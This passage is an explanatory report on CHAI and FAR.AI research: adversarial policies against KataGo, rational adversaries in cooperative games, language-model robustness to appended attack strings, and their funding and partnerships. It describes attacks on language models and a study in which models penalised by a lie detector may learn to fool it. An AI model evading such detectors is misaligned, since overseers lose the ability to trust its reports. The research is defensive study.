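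The attack is good evidence for their diagnosis. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none had exploited the cyclic weakness. People could therefore infer little from KataGo's long record of excellent play about how it would handle rare positions.

It is weaker evidence for their remedy, because nobody built a Go program on provable foundations for comparison. The closest example was the passing fix, which used an exact algorithm to identify safe territory. It stopped the passing trick completely, but it fixed only one weakness and created another. Proofs can also fail to carry over to real systems. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's self-play did not produce one.

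FAR.AI's researchers drew a more practical lesson. Wang and colleagues wrote that making a system more capable is not enough and that robustness will take "a dedicated effort". Russell was a co-author, so he presumably saw no conflict with his own conclusion. In *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work on defences, Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) added that robustness is likely to be even harder to achieve in settings more complicated than Go.

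The first half of this lesson is well supported, since KataGo was far better than any human and still lost to a novice-level program. Capability did help a little, because the adversary won less often when KataGo searched more. It is less certain whether dedicated effort can solve the problem. All three defences failed, although some increased the computing power needed for an attack. But defending against any one known attack took little computing power, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them over the team's nine rounds.

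Go may be a special case, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged. The programs they beat had all learned in much the same way, and most of the reliable attacks exploit the same kind of shape. The attackers could also practise without limit against an opponent that never changed. A company could prevent this by updating its system or limiting access. Other training methods, such as playing against a varied population of opponents, might produce more robust programs, but neither paper tested them on Go.

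In other ways, Go should be one of the easier places to achieve robustness. An attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and the program is trained specifically to beat an opponent. An amateur can defend against the cyclic attack almost every time by capturing the group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. If a superhuman program cannot learn this from thousands of examples, robustness may well be hard to achieve elsewhere too. Tseng and colleagues point out that image classifiers and language models also fail badly on inputs designed to fool them. But those systems learn differently and face different attacks, so the win rates against KataGo don't measure how vulnerable they are.

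## A university centre and a nonprofit, 2023 to 2026

After the first Go paper, the research Gleave had begun at CHAI split in two. Russell's group at Berkeley extended adversarial policies to games where the players are on the same side, while FAR.AI began studying weaknesses in language models.

### Adversaries that have to cooperate

In Go and the simulated robot games, one player's gain is the other's loss, so self-play at least rewards each player for finding the other's weaknesses. In a cooperative game, both players receive the same reward, and exposing a partner's weakness lowers it for both. Agents trained by self-play therefore learn to avoid each other's weaknesses, and often play well with copies of themselves but badly with anyone else. This problem matters to CHAI because its original model of a human and a robot is a cooperative game in which both share a reward.

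In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to use adversaries in such games. Five of the six authors, including Russell, were at Berkeley. The sixth, Michael Dennis, had moved to Google DeepMind after his doctorate at CHAI.

The 2019 method trains an adversary to make the victim's reward as low as possible. In a cooperative game the adversary can do this by wrecking the shared task, and the victim can do nothing about it. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage and illustrate it with a small game. The victim chooses A or B, the adversary chooses C, D or E, and both receive the number shown:

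| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Victim plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary trained the old way always plays E. The victim then gets −1 whatever it does, so it learns nothing from the experience.

The remedy is to require that the adversary's policy be a best response to at least one policy that a partner might have. If $U(\pi_v, \pi_\alpha)$ is the reward the victim can expect when it follows policy $\pi_v$ and the adversary follows $\pi_\alpha$, the adversary's problem becomes

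$$\min_{\pi_\alpha} U(\pi_v, \pi_\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_\alpha \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some partner policy } \pi',$$

where $\mathrm{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of policies that earn the adversary the most when its partner follows $\pi'$.

This rules out E, because C or D always earns more. It allows D, which is the best reply to B. So if the victim plays A, the adversary plays D and both get 0. Now the victim can learn something, since B would have earned it 1. Suppose it plays A with probability $p$. It can expect $p$ against C and $1-p$ against D, and the adversary will pick whichever is lower. The victim's best choice is therefore

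$$\max_p \min(p,\, 1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad \text{at } p = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

By playing A and B equally often, it can expect at least 0.5 with any partner that meets the requirement. The requirement changes nothing in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, because an adversary that minimises the victim's reward also maximises its own and so is already a best response to the victim.

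It is hard to build this requirement directly into the training of a neural network. Lauffer and colleagues instead gave the adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary trains to earn as much as it can with the manipulator, which gives it no reason to sabotage the task. The manipulator's aim is to turn the adversary into a bad partner for the victim. If $\theta$ and $\theta^M$ are the weights of the adversary's and manipulator's networks, the main steps are

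$$\theta' = \theta + \nabla_{\theta}\, U(\theta, \theta^M), \qquad \theta^M \leftarrow \theta^M - \nabla_{\theta^M}\, U_{\text{victim}}(\theta').$$

The first step works out how the adversary would change to do better with the manipulator. The second adjusts the manipulator so that this change harms the victim more. In the small game, the manipulator could take the victim's place and play B. The adversary would learn to answer with D, and would then fail with a victim that plays A. In practice, the adversary also plays a small share of its training games with the victim, so that the victim's behaviour is somewhat familiar to it.

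One test used *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup in a shared kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, an agent trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the adversary. The agent's strategy relied on the cooks moving around each other clockwise, but the adversary went counterclockwise, so each relied on the other to get out of the way. Going counterclockwise is also a sensible way to share a kitchen, and a human partner might well do it.

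In another game, two players collect red and green coins and earn a point if they meet and produce the same colour. Lauffer and colleagues hid each player's position from the other and tried two attacks. The simpler one looked for a rational partner with whom the victim would score badly. The regret attack looked for a rational partner with whom the victim would score badly but another player could score well. These are some of the victims' average rewards:

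| How the victim trained | End of training | Simpler attack | Regret attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a rational adversary | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational adversary seeking regret | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The self-play victim would have looked robust if the researchers had tried only the simpler attack. The other two victims were much more robust to the regret attack, and the last lost little of its reward in training. The old kind of adversary reduced every victim's reward to zero by collecting no coins, so the researchers learned nothing about any of the victims from it.

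There is no proof that the method produces truly rational adversaries. The requirement is also lenient, since a policy that suits only a very strange partner still passes. All the partners in these experiments were programs, so it is not yet known how much the training would help an agent work with people.

### Language models at FAR.AI

Attackers were still ahead when the work on defending KataGo ended. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) asked in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* whether this would change as models grew and both sides used more computing power. Seven of the eight authors listed FAR.AI as an affiliation, and none listed Berkeley. The final version appeared at a machine learning conference in 2025.

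They tested two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training). Most of the tasks were classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam or a film review is positive. The attacks added a short string to the text without changing the right answer. The success rate was the share of examples a model got wrong after the attack, counting only those it had got right before, so that a lack of ability was not mistaken for a lack of robustness.

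Without safety training, bigger models were not reliably safer. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, the attack was more successful against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against it, worked much better. In each round, the researchers created 200 new attacked examples against the current model, then trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, the attacks' success rate fell from above 90 percent to below 20 percent within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power. They also better resisted attacks that differed slightly from those in training, but no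 model resisted one that differed a lot.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues held the success rate at 2 percent and measured how much computing power an attacker needed, $A$, as the defender spent more on adversarial training, $D$. On a logarithmic scale the results for each model lay roughly on a line, so that

$$A \propto D^{m}, \quad m < 1.$$

If the defender doubles its compute, the attacker can keep up by multiplying its own by $2^m$, which was less than two at every model size studied. If $m$ is one half, for example, the attacker needs only 41 percent more compute.

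Howe and colleagues also found that, for a given amount of defence, attackers needed more compute to attack larger models. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. But that is an extrapolation from models that are small by current standards, and mostly from classifiers rather than models that write answers. It also assumes that the defender can train against attacks like those it will face, which was hard to do for KataGo.

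FAR.AI's newer projects, described in *Research*, include testing AI companies' safeguards and detecting deception by language models. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) raises a problem much like the one in Go. If researchers penalise a model whenever a detector flags a lie, the model may learn either to be honest or to fool the detector. The penalty reduced deception when the detector detected most lies and the training kept the model close to its original behaviour. In a follow-up from June 2026, listed on FAR.AI's page about Gleave, undetected deception fell as models grew, provided the detector had been trained on data like the model's own.

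### People, money and output

CHAI relies heavily on doctoral students, who work with professors and postdocs and usually leave when they graduate. In the year to spring 2023, apparently the last for which it released a progress report, its students published 32 papers. CHAI also reported that three postdocs, four affiliated professors and two graduate students had joined. It had a few full-time researchers, including Jonathan Stray, who works on the systems that recommend news and other content online.

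FAR.AI hires most of its researchers, but it also works with doctoral students. In mid-2026, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* listed 43 staff, of whom 20 were technical and eight ran events and programmes. Nikolaus Howe, a doctoral student in Montréal, started the project on language models and led the writing, while FAR.AI's engineers did much of the programming. This arrangement resembles the service FAR.AI launched with in 2022.

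Paper counts are not a fair way to compare the two organisations, because the available figures cover different years and FAR.AI produces much besides papers. It tests models for the companies that build them, sometimes before release, and publishes software and rankings of how safely models behave. In *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, FAR.AI says it aims to get safety methods into use as well as invent them. Lauffer and colleagues' paper is more typical of university research. It presents a new formal definition, an algorithm and experiments in small games.

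FAR.AI now appears to have much more money than CHAI. It secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). CHAI's largest known recent grant is $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year, from Open Philanthropy, which last updated the amount in April 2024. Including the 2016 launch grant, Open Philanthropy's support for CHAI totals about $17.5 million.

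The gap in annual budgets may be smaller than this suggests, because FAR.AI did not say how many years its commitments cover and CHAI has other income. The cooperative-games research, for instance, drew on Open Philanthropy's gift to CHAI, a contract with the US defence research agency DARPA and a fellowship that Russell holds from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Lauffer had his own fellowships.

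Some funders support both organisations. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt Sciences are among FAR.AI's main supporters, and Gleave and Russell have both received fellowships from the same Schmidt programme, as FAR.AI announced in *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, supports the AI Safety Fund, which in turn funds FAR.AI. FAR.AI has continued to criticise those companies, though this funding could make it harder to do so. In February 2026 it reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to write persuasive material on extreme topics.

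FAR.AI planned to use the new money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical governance team and take on over 20 fellows annually. In July 2026 it opened its first foreign office, in Singapore. According to *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026), FAR.AI is working with Singapore's media regulator on how chatbots persuade people, and has worked with the country's cybersecurity agency on the security of AI agents. The European Commission's AI Office chose FAR.AI to lead research on the risk that AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

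CHAI's known government work has involved more advice and less testing. Russell met officials and legislators from many countries in 2022 and 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and Stray co-wrote a brief on recommendation algorithms for a US Supreme Court case. CHAI also held its first government-funded workshop in October 2022, for 51 people, with money from the US National Science Foundation. The two organisations' roles overlap, since FAR.AI also advises governments and holds policy conferences. *FAR.AI is a research & education non-profit* announces two for 2027, in Washington and Brussels.

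### Was the work too big for a university?

FAR.AI repeats its claim to take on research "too resource-intensive for academia" in *FAR.AI*, its page on a donation website. The Go papers only partly support the claim.

The attacks came to need much more computing. Each adversary of 2019 took hours on four processor cores, while the cyclic attack took about a seventh as much computing as KataGo's own training. The cyclic attack was also far larger than Berkeley's recent cooperative-games project, in which each run took at most a day on a single graphics processor. But researchers at Berkeley and MIT helped carry out the attack, so academics with a partner could evidently do work on that scale. It is not clear who paid for the computing.

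FAR.AI later set up its own computing cluster, which it shares with partner organisations, according to *What's New at FAR.AI*. Howe and colleagues still lacked the computing power to go beyond 14 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family, which goes up to 72 billion.

The claim is more convincing if "resources" includes engineers. Howe's project began in June 2023 and took about two years. Ian McKenzie rebuilt the code to run on several processors at once, Oskar Hollinsworth reorganised the data and fixed serious bugs, and Tom Tseng ran many of the later tests. Michał Zajac, who had set up much of the original computing system, left after six months, and the others continued. A doctoral student can seldom get help from so many colleagues for so long, particularly when the work will not count towards the colleagues' own degrees.

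There is no public sign that CHAI and FAR.AI agreed to divide the field, and their subjects still overlap. CHAI named robustness as one of its research areas in 2023 and held sessions on language models at its workshop that year, while FAR.AI has continued to study a neural network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The division probably arose because Gleave built a team of engineers at FAR.AI, while Russell and Dennis kept working on game theory with new students.

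### What they still do together

The latest known papers by both Russell and Gleave are from 2023, although other people from the two organisations may have written together since. Apart from the Go paper, two date from after FAR.AI's launch. One describes *imitation*, the software package for reward learning that CHAI kept. The other is *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), by Joar Skalse, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, Russell, Alessandro Abate and Gleave. It concerns a problem Gleave had met when comparing reward functions. Data about what people want may fit several reward functions equally well, which matters only if those functions lead to different behaviour.

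Both papers continue the research Gleave did as a student more than they reflect FAR.AI's later programme. Gleave lists Skalse and Farrugia-Roberts among the students he advised.

People from each organisation also spoke at the other's workshops. Gleave helped organise two CHAI workshops and spoke at both, on reward learning in 2022 and on the Go attack in 2023. The 2023 workshop drew over 200 people, more than any earlier CHAI workshop. Russell was one of 11 invited speakers at a FAR.AI workshop for 129 people in July 2024, according to *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*.

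Their most formal partnership was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings where Chinese and Western scientists discuss the dangers of advanced AI. FAR.AI organised it in October 2023 in partnership with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts international discussions, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* lists the same three partners. Russell convened the dialogue with Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang.

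CHAI's formal role in the series then seems to have shrunk. Russell helped convene the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, but FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* names the Berggruen Institute and the Safe AI Forum as the partners. The forum was at the time a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI. Its founders, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, had worked with FAR.AI on the first meeting.

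FAR.AI was legally responsible for the Safe AI Forum until the second half of 2024, when the forum became independent and took the dialogues and their leaders with it. FAR.AI describes this as "spinning out" in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. FAR.AI had left its own fiscal sponsor in a similar way two years earlier.
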